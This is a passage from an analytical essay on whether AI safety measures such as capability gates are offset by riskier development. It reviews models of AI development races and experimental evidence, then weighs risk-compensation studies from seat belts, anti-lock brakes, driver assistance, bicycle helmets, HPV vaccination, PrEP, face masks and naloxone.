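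These are good reasons to think the yearly risk will not reach zero, but they do not show that the dangerous period will last long enough for delay to backfire. Governments might stop the most dangerous development during the years gained, or the damage might stop growing. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that if damage has a maximum level, their argument applies only until AI can cause that much.

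The argument also covers only the first failure, and the paper discusses an example of how this can mislead. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. The paper replies that AI differs because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and because an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. That is possible, but the case against safety measures then depends on how people respond to disasters, which the four premises leave out.

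The argument applies less well to capability gates than to chalk. Deleting a model's knowledge of viruses may prevent some failures, but it also limits how much damage a failing or stolen model can do in that field. The paper discusses a similar case, handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. It says these could be a great idea, but still warns that measures that limit damage may encourage faster development of more powerful AI. The answer therefore still depends on how developers respond.

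### What rivals change

A developer with rivals has a further reason to turn a safety improvement into extra capability, which may decide who wins. Trager and four colleagues study this in the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Each company in the model chooses how much risk of disaster to accept, and accepting more risk makes its system more capable if no disaster happens.

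In this model, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Companies then build more capable and riskier systems to beat each other, which may cancel the whole benefit. They stop at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance costs too much to be worth pursuing. Once companies reach it, safety improvements always reduce risk. Like the limit on C in the single-developer model, the boundary leads to the odd conclusion that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary.

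The two models differ on how likely a safeguard is to backfire completely. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In its model, it happens only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The single-developer model has no competition, but it also assumes that safety work helps at every level of deployment. Real gates often don't help at every level, as the filtered but more capable Kimi model showed, so an offset share of 1.8 is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

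*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster caused by either state hurts both. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins, relative to what it would lose in a disaster.

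In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version early if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the states deploy it if the one behind catches up. Below about 17 per cent, they deploy it at every stage. Lowering the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent therefore raises the total risk. Lowering it further brings the total risk back down, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version whenever they can. The percentages come from numbers chosen for illustration, but the pattern also appears when the model has more than two states or when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

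Higher enmity raises the total risk but leaves less room for compensation, because hostile states deploy even when the technology is very unsafe. The same reasoning applies to a state that is behind. It gives up if it is far behind, but if it still has a fair chance of winning, it may deploy before it understands the technology, and might become more careful if it caught up. If AI companies behave the same way, a gate would offer more net protection when used by a lagging company that was going to release regardless than when used by a cautious leader.

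In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), states that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A gated launch could either reduce competition or lead to safety cuts, because competitors can learn from it roughly how far ahead the developer is.

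### More rivals, or fewer

Whether more companies make a race riskier depends on what they give up for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the industry's total resources are fixed, adding companies shifts a larger share to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

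The model doesn't include gates. Its closest equivalent is extra resources for each company, which a cheap gate might free by replacing more expensive safety work. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can lower or raise the risk depending on whether the market is below or above a critical size. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few companies, extra resources may reduce the risk because each company can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

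*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite result about the number of rivals. In its model, each rival chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any rival goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. All the rivals end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level set by the most reckless of them. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, having two rivals is the worst case. As more join, a slight loosening is less likely to change who wins, so each rival has less to gain from it.

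Polborn's model can also show what a safety improvement does. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows the same curve as in the single-developer model, with looseness in place of C. Suppose also that each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and that winning is worth half as much as avoiding the catastrophe. The lowest risk that rivals can sustain is then 9.5 per cent with two of them and 4.2 per cent with ten. In both cases the offset share is 1, because doubling S leads the rivals to make their restrictions twice as loose, which keeps the risk unchanged until they have no restrictions left to remove.

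The models differ on numbers mainly because restraint has no direct cost in Polborn's earlier model, whereas safety takes resources away from speed in the later one. Real gates have features of both. A classifier safeguard takes money and staff to build and run, and makes the product less useful to some customers.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead study when two companies will stop developing a technology. In their model, advancing the technology creates the danger, and a company that stops cannot restart. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a single company would. The stopping point depends on when the proportional gain in profit from further development no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. A safety improvement that lowers that rate at every level of technology therefore makes both the earliest and latest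 possible stopping points later. If companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may never stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can slow down, pause and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of that research. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can, both could still race at full speed. In Gan's summary, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A safeguard that lowered the risk could therefore make an endless race possible where fear had prevented one.

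### A race in the laboratory

None of these models was fitted to real developers' behaviour, and there is little experimental evidence either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately: 2.4 units of game money instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

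The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a player who had chosen unsafe development half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

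Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. They found no significant difference. This is surprising because the payoffs favoured a change. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, starting unsafe was a stable strategy at 60 per cent, while at 90 per cent the only stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

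The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would play unsafe. The main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

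The players did not make measurably more unsafe choices when the maximum risk fell from 90 to 60 per cent. If AI companies behaved the same way, a gate would directly cause little compensation, and most of its protection would remain. The larger danger would come from rivals. If a gate led one company to release early, competitors without an equally good gate might hurry to match it. An estimate of the offset share based only on the company with the gate would leave out that harm.

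The experiment can't establish how large either effect is. Finding no difference between two groups doesn't prove there is none, and the direct estimates for both higher-risk groups suggested somewhat safer play than at 10 per cent. Players risked only their own winnings from a short game, while an AI developer puts other people at risk and answers to investors, customers and regulators. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would play without competition.

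The experiment's most important gap, as a test of risk compensation, is that no player received a safeguard. Each person played at one level of risk throughout, so the results compare different people in more and less dangerous races. Researchers could test risk compensation more directly by lowering the risk halfway through a race, telling one or both players, and measuring whether they speed up.

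## Weigh the evidence from cars and drivers

Governments and carmakers have made driving safer many times since the 1960s, which gives researchers a rough version of that experiment. Some researchers have measured behaviour, such as speed or following distance, and others have counted outcomes, such as crashes and deaths. Riskier behaviour alone does not show that driving has become more dangerous, because a driver who follows a little closer with much better brakes may still be safer than before.

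### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring several safety features in new cars. Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without such features, so the rules should have cut deaths by about 17 per cent.

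To test this prediction, the economist Sam Peltzman fitted a statistical model to yearly US death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the rules. The model related the death rate to accident costs, income, alcohol use, driving speed, the share of young drivers and a time trend. He then projected it forward to 1972 and compared the projection with the actual deaths.

Total deaths were about as high as the model projected would occur without the rules, which is an offset share of about 1. Fewer car occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Later that year, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) made the milder claim that the evidence broadly fits some increase in risk-taking.

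His explanation was that drivers trade safety for time. A car that protects them better makes hurrying less dangerous, so they hurry more. The economist David Henderson describes the reverse on Econlib. When his daughter unbuckled her belt to fetch a book from the back of the car, he slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55. Few people doubt that drivers sometimes behave like this, but people disagree about how much of the safety benefit it cancels.

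Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed that the standards reduced deaths, and that these data did not support the theory of driver behaviour. The rise in motorcyclists' deaths is also weak evidence about car drivers, because many more people were riding motorcycles by 1972.

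The projection is the weakest part of the method. Suppose the death rate in 1972 was 19 per cent below its 1965 level. If it would have fallen by 3 per cent a year without the rules, the rules achieved nothing. If it would have fallen by only 1 per cent a year, the rules cut deaths by 13 per cent, which is most of what the engineers predicted. Nineteen yearly figures are too few to determine which trend would have continued. Joksch made a similar point in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), an exchange with Peltzman, by building a model of pedestrian deaths to illustrate how people can misuse trends.

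Later studies using similar methods found less compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but judged that the engineering benefits "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws offer a better test because US states passed them at different times. Researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that haven't, instead of projecting a national trend. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists show whether drivers became more dangerous, since a driver's belt can't protect anyone outside the car.

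Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Secondary enforcement, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Primary enforcement, which let police stop drivers for the belt alone, raised it by about 22. Each extra point of belt use nationwide saved an estimated 136 lives a year, and deaths among people outside cars did not rise significantly.

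The same data can also be made to support Peltzman, because people may wear belts more where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful in a simple comparison. The table shows how Cohen and Einav's estimate of the effect of belt use on deaths outside cars changed as they accounted for this.

| Comparison | Change in deaths outside cars when belt use rises by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Between states with more and less belt use | 1.6 per cent more |
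| Within each state over time | 1.2 per cent fewer |
| Using only the changes in belt use that followed the laws | 0.4 per cent fewer, not significant |

The last comparison is the most convincing, but its margin of error runs from about 3 per cent fewer deaths to 2 per cent more, so it does not rule out moderate risk compensation.

One of Cohen and Einav's other estimates fits Peltzman's theory. In states that went straight to primary enforcement, deaths inside cars fell by about 6 per cent while deaths outside them rose by about 9 per cent. The rise disappeared in another version of the model, and they suspected that some unexplained factor other than belt use had caused it.

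Taken at face value, that estimate gives a pessimistic offset share. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A primary law in every state would save about 2,070 people inside cars and cause about 440 more deaths outside them, so it would still save a net 1,630 lives a year. If more dangerous driving had also raised deaths inside cars by 9 per cent, the belts alone would have saved about 4,700 people, and the offset share would be 1 − 1,630/4,700, or 0.65.

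Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths inside cars, and most estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside them. The increase that had puzzled Cohen and Einav was no longer significant over the longer period. A few other estimates showed more deaths outside cars, including some that weighted populous states more heavily, so the evidence against compensation is strong but not uniform.

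### Wilde's fixed level of risk

In Peltzman's model, drivers may keep part of a safety gain. Under Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, a seat belt law should stop saving lives once drivers have adjusted to it, if their target level of risk stays the same.

Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit of a primary law grew over time, the opposite of what adaptation should have caused. Deaths inside cars were about 5 per cent lower in the year the law took effect and 9 per cent lower after four or more years. A second statistical method gave 4 and 8 per cent.

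Cohen and Einav's national totals count against Wilde once they are adjusted for population growth. Deaths per mile fell between 1983 and 1997 while the number of road deaths showed no clear trend, which could suggest that Americans used up the extra safety by driving further. But the population grew by roughly 15 per cent over those years, so the average person's risk of dying on the road fell.

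Defenders of risk homeostasis can reply that the target level of risk must have fallen. It may have, but unless someone measures the target separately, the theory then fits any result. The evidence therefore counts heavily against a fixed target and much less against partial compensation.

### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

The best evidence for Wilde comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so the driver can still steer. In early tests, drivers braked from a set speed. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the shorter stopping distances on wet roads led to optimistic predictions. But on the road, drivers choose their own speed, and the results were disappointing. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, summarised studies in which an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled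 the brakes' advantage.

Researchers in Munich tested Wilde's prediction that anti-lock brakes would not reduce crashes. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the taxis' crash records from 1981 to 1983 and measurements of acceleration, behaviour and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have significantly fewer crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Passengers and other road users shared the added risk.

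This is strong evidence because it combines random assignment with measures of both behaviour and crashes over several years. But it covers only one group of professional drivers. Private motorists may respond less, because they spend less time learning what their brakes can do and don't earn more by finishing trips sooner.

In Norway, researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. Airbags were not linked to following distance, which suggests that people compensate more for a device that prevents crashes than for one that protects them during a crash. Neither device was linked to speed, though heavy traffic may have kept drivers from going as fast as they liked. The study observed each driver at only one time, did not randomly assign the devices, and did not count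 crashes. If the shorter gaps caused harm, passengers and people in the car ahead would have borne part of it.

Even without compensation, anti-lock brakes could have a poor record if many drivers can't use them properly. Researchers at the British laboratory TRL found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with these brakes. They suggested that the design kept many people from benefiting, perhaps because younger men can press the pedal harder.

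Better brakes can also move harm to other people without any change in driving. In crash records from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster leaves the driver behind less room to stop. Still, drivers don't cancel out every improvement in a car's handling. Electronic stability control, a later system that helps drivers keep control in a skid, seems to have reduced almost every kind of crash except those with pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

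Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers instead of comparing states. They combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with crash records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the devices' effects from the buyers' habits. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

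That inference is stronger than the data allow. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so if drivers compensated for it, collisions should have become more common. The researchers found no significant change, which is at least as consistent with drivers behaving as before. The injury result is also weak, because only 16 crashes in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers expected airbags to reduce injuries by 20 per cent, which would have prevented about three of those crashes' injuries even if every car had had an airbag. The result for anti-lock brakes fits compensation better, since the brakes should have prevented collisions, but the researchers had no data on speed or following distance. They also didn't show who bore any added harm.

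### Stock-car racing

Risk compensation is easier to see in racing because observers record every crash and every driver faces the same rules. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main US stock-car series, and found that drivers crashed more often as their cars protected them better. The extra crashes offset only part of the reduction in injuries.

NASCAR began requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint in 2001. Pope and Tollison (2010), quoted by Econlib, found that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers but raised the number of crashes per race. The restraint may not account for the whole drop in injuries, because tracks began installing energy-absorbing walls soon afterwards.

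If the restraint did cause both changes, drivers compensated a great deal, but the offset share for serious injuries was still close to 0 because the restraint was so effective. The many extra crashes mostly cost the teams money for repairs. But on a public road, a driver with such a restraint might hit someone without one.

### Driver assistance

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed the driver has chosen and slows it for the vehicle ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, lent 40 Boston-area drivers a car with this feature for about four weeks. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) found that drivers were more likely to speed with the system on (95 per cent) than when driving manually (77 per cent). The study looked only at free-flowing traffic,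 so a difference in congestion can't easily explain the result.

Drivers went only a little over 1 mile an hour faster with the technology, according to CBT News' *Drivers speeding more with ADAS tech, IIHS study finds*. Insurance Journal (2021) reported this as a 10 per cent higher risk of a fatal crash, but the researchers calculated that figure from speed, not from observed crashes. The calculation also leaves out the system's benefits, such as longer following distances and fewer lane changes. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) says only that speeding may be undermining those benefits. If it does, other road users share the added harm. Four weeks is also too short to show how people drive once the car is no longer new to them.

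Partial automation adds lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crash rates in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on highways than Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. But the difference was even larger, at 43 per cent, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers rarely use the system. This suggests that the highway difference may not be due to partial automation.

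The automation was therefore probably not the cause. Cars with the automation may have had better headlights, which would explain why the difference in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark, and their buyers may have driven differently. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone. In 2026 Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 that the institute's data still showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering (*The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*).

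Driver inattention may partly explain why partial automation has shown no safety benefit, but the systems also had little room to improve safety. Only 6 per cent of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were of the types and on the roads that partial automation could affect, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Many drivers also leave the automation switched off. Without an estimate of what it would have achieved if drivers had not changed their behaviour, nobody can calculate how much of the benefit that change offset.

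Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. Cicchino found that Rogues with the system had 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on highways than those without it, close to the figure for many other makes. If the system caused the whole fall, the share of the expected reduction offset by compensation is at most 1 − 0.49/1, or about 0.5, for these crashes, because the expected reduction can't exceed 100 per cent. The offset share may be far lower, since nobody expected the brakes to prevent every crash.

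Insurance claims support the same conclusion. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports on Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023. Cars with emergency braking and a collision warning had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the fullest set of features had 39 per cent fewer. Injury claims by other people were 9 and 21 per cent lower, although the second figure was not statistically significant. These claims should have risen if drivers had compensated by endangering others. HLDI (2025), the IIHS affiliate that did the analysis, also found that the more advanced sets were generally associated with larger reductions in both cheap and expensive claims. However, the newer cars had better versions of each feature, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

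A driverless car has no driver who might respond to added safety by taking more risks. IIHS (2026) reported in July that Waymo's cars have crash rates 68 per cent lower than human drivers'. Waymo can still respond to that safety by sending its cars to more places, and IIHS wants better tracking of safety as it expands.

### Why both sides can cite good studies

Much of the disagreement comes from the predictions researchers use to judge a safety device. Engineering estimates usually assume that the device doesn't change how much or how people drive. Winston and colleagues point out that the popular claim that airbags had saved some 3,000 lives assumes that everyone saved would have had the same crash without an airbag. If drivers take more risks because they have airbags, that figure is too high. But a prediction can also be too high for other reasons, and it is then a mistake to attribute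 the whole gap between predicted and actual benefits to riskier driving.

NHTSA estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an offset share between 0.46 and 0.73. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to NHTSA's use of data from drivers in fatal crashes to measure belt use, and they found no significant evidence of more dangerous driving.

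Self-selection can bias results in either direction. Careful people buy safer cars, which makes a device look better than it is and can hide compensation. People also protect themselves more where the danger is greater, which can make protection look harmful. Random assignment avoids both problems, but only the Munich researchers used it to test a safety device over several years of ordinary work.

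Drivers may need months to discover what a new device lets them do, so an early study can miss compensation. Over longer periods, changes in roads, cars and medical care can also affect the results. The seat belt results are persuasive partly because they cover decades and compare states that changed their laws in different years.

The table shows what each group of studies can support. The studies of speed and following distance do not yield an offset share, because calculating one requires an outcome such as crashes or deaths.

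| Evidence | What researchers measured | Time covered | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman's study of US rules | Deaths | Up to 7 years | About 1, but disputed |
| Seat belt laws (Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues) | Deaths | Up to 35 years | Near 0, or 0.65 on the pessimistic reading |
| Munich taxis, anti-lock brakes | Crashes and behaviour | 3 years of crashes | Near 1 |
| Norwegian taxis | Following distance and speed | A single trip | None |
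| Airbags and anti-lock brakes (Winston and colleagues) | Crashes and injuries | Up to 5 years | Too uncertain to estimate |
| Stock-car racing | Crashes and injuries | Several seasons | Below 1 for injuries |
| Adaptive cruise control (Monfort and colleagues) | Speed | 4 weeks | None |
| Automatic emergency braking (Cicchino) | Crashes | About 5 years | At most about 0.5 for rear-end crashes |

The sounder studies therefore support offset shares from about 0 for seat belt laws to about 1 for anti-lock brakes, with emergency braking at about 0.5 or lower. The anti-lock brake figure is an upper estimate, because some of the benefit may have been lost when drivers could not use the brakes properly. None of these studies gives good evidence of a share above 1, so someone who expects a capability gate to backfire completely will need evidence from outside road safety.

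## Weigh the evidence from health and protective equipment

Outside road safety, the closest evidence of a complete backfire comes from studies of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Two economists found that easier access to naloxone did not reduce deaths overall and may have increased them in one region of the United States, but other researchers found that deaths fell. Critics also predicted that people would take more risks when protected by bicycle helmets, a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, preventive HIV drugs or face masks. Researchers mostly found little or no such effect, with a few exceptions that help show when to expect it.

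### Bicycle helmets

A helmet could make a cyclist less careful, or make drivers less careful around the cyclist. In 2007, the psychologist Ian Walker tested the effect on drivers by riding around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors on his bicycle, sometimes wearing a helmet. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him, and drivers passed an average of 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore the helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (Olivier and Walter, 2013) reanalysed his data and found a smaller difference of 5.8 centimetres after accounting for the size of the vehicle, the city and his distance from the kerb.

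They then looked at passes closer than 1 metre, a common legal or recommended minimum. These made up 5.2 per cent of passes with the helmet and 4.1 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The difference became significant only when they counted passes within 1.5 or 2 metres as close. They concluded that drivers were giving up space beyond what a safe pass required.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, put the overall shift at 0.23 standard deviations. They objected that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards most of the information and leaves too little data to find an effect. Their objection is reasonable, since only about 110 passes were within a metre. Olivier and Walter themselves calculated that reliably detecting a small effect on close passes would take about 14,000 passes, six times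 as many as Walker recorded.

Both sides therefore agree that drivers came slightly closer, but disagree about whether it matters. The data can't settle that, because they include no collisions and only one cyclist, who knew when he was wearing a helmet.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet changes the wearer's own behavior. They told 80 participants that the study was tracking eye movements, and randomly assigned each to wear a tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then inflated a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing that round's earnings if it burst. The helmet group averaged 40 pumps and the cap group 31, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet could not protect anyone in this game, so the result suggests that wearing it made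 people bolder in general, rather than that they calculated they could trade some safety for another benefit.

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat Gamble and Walker's finding with 40 people and a different gambling game. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, but a study with only 20 people in each group would miss an effect of the original size more often than not. The researchers also used the same thrill-seeking questionnaire. Gamble and Walker's helmet group had scored 23 on it and their cap group 19, but Schmidt and colleagues' two groups scored almost the same, 22.5 and 22.1.

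*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of risk compensation, the idea that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen did not support it, three had mixed results, and two, both from Walker's laboratory, supported it. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

That count overstates the evidence against compensation, because most of the studies have the same self-selection problem as studies of people who buy safer cars. For example, several found that drunk cyclists were less likely to be wearing a helmet.

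Only three of the studies, all Norwegian, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, 35 people rode 0.4 kilometres downhill in Oslo. Those who brought their own helmets rode more slowly without them, while people unused to helmets showed no difference in speed. The Norwegian researchers counted this as risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues did not, because the helmet users slowed down when they lost protection rather than speeding up when they gained it.

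The distinction matters for a helmet law, which puts helmets on people who don't usually wear them. Regular wearers may slow down without a helmet because riding without one feels strange. New wearers might speed up only once they are used to the helmet. A randomised experiment in 2018 gave cyclists who didn't usually wear helmets time to get used to one, and they still did not ride more slowly when they took it off. This is better evidence against compensation than the count of 18 studies to 2, though the experiment measured only speed.

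### Protection against sexually transmitted infections

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. The HPV vaccine works best before people become sexually active, so health services offer it to children of about 11 to 13. Some critics feared that vaccination would encourage them to have sex earlier or less carefully.

Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this in Ontario, which started offering the vaccine free to eighth-grade girls in 2007. They compared girls born just early enough to miss the offer with girls born just late enough to get it, so the girls' attitudes to sex could not affect which group they were in. Among the 260,493 girls studied, vaccination had no detectable effect on the risk of pregnancy or of other sexually transmitted infections. The estimate was a 4 per cent decrease, with a margin of error from a 19 per cent decrease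 to a 14 per cent increase.

Jena, Goldman and Seabury (2015) used US insurance records and found that vaccination had no significant effect on girls' rates of sexually transmitted infection, once they allowed for earlier differences in those rates. In the year after vaccination, 6.8 of every 1,000 vaccinated girls had an infection, compared with 4.2 of every 1,000 unvaccinated girls. That comparison alone could suggest compensation, but the vaccinated girls had also had more infections in the year before, 4.3 per 1,000 compared with 2.8.

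Preventive HIV drugs, known as PrEP, are a harder test, because fear of HIV is a major reason for using condoms. An ordinary drug trial can't show whether people compensate, since participants don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo. In the English PROUD trial, McCormack and colleagues (2016) therefore told people what they were getting. They randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP either immediately or a year later. Three men in the immediate group and 20 in the delayed group caught HIV, so the rate was 86 per cent lower among those who started immediately.

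That figure already includes any change in behaviour. Since no drug can prevent more than 100 per cent of infections, the offset share for HIV was at most 1 − 0.86, or 0.14. At the pessimistic end of the trial's margin of error, it was at most 0.36. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Traeger and colleagues (2019) found an increase in other sexually transmitted infections in an Australian PrEP programme. Among 1,378 participants with earlier test results, the rate rose by 41 per cent after they joined. Much of this came from more frequent testing, which finds infections that would otherwise be missed. After the researchers adjusted for testing, the increase was 12 per cent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 23 per cent. The study had no randomised comparison group, so infections may have been rising anyway.

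If PrEP did cause the increase, the increase had little effect on the harm that the drug prevents but added to harms that it doesn't prevent. The same could happen with a capability gate, since wider use increases the risks that the gate doesn't cover.

### Face masks

Early in the Covid pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks might give people a false sense of security. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) looked for evidence of this in earlier trials of masks against respiratory infections. Six trials, covering more than 2,000 households, had also measured hand washing. None suggested that masks made people wash their hands less, and in two of them the mask groups reported washing more. However, none of the trials was designed to test for risk compensation.

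Later researchers watched people in public. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* used video from Dutch cities and found no sign that people in masks kept less distance from others. Aranguren and colleagues did find some compensation in Paris, but it reduced distance by only 1 to 4 centimetres.

Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a different kind of response when they used phone location data to compare US states and counties before and after mask mandates. Under the mandates, people spent an average of 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants, where the risk of infection was high. They could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. They controlled for many other influences, but people may also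 have gone out more because they were tired of staying in or because officials were relaxing other restrictions.

These findings are compatible. A street camera records only people who have already left home, so it can't show whether masks led more people to go out. People may have behaved just as carefully in public but spent more time there. Similarly, if gating an AI model mainly changes how many people have the model, a study of how carefully people use it would miss the main effect.

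### Naloxone

US states passed laws at different times to make naloxone easier to get, so researchers could compare states much as they had for seat belt laws. In *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no measurable net reduction in deaths. They argue that because naloxone makes an overdose less likely to kill, some people use more opioids or stronger ones. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported a 14 per cent increase in opioid-related deaths in the Midwest.

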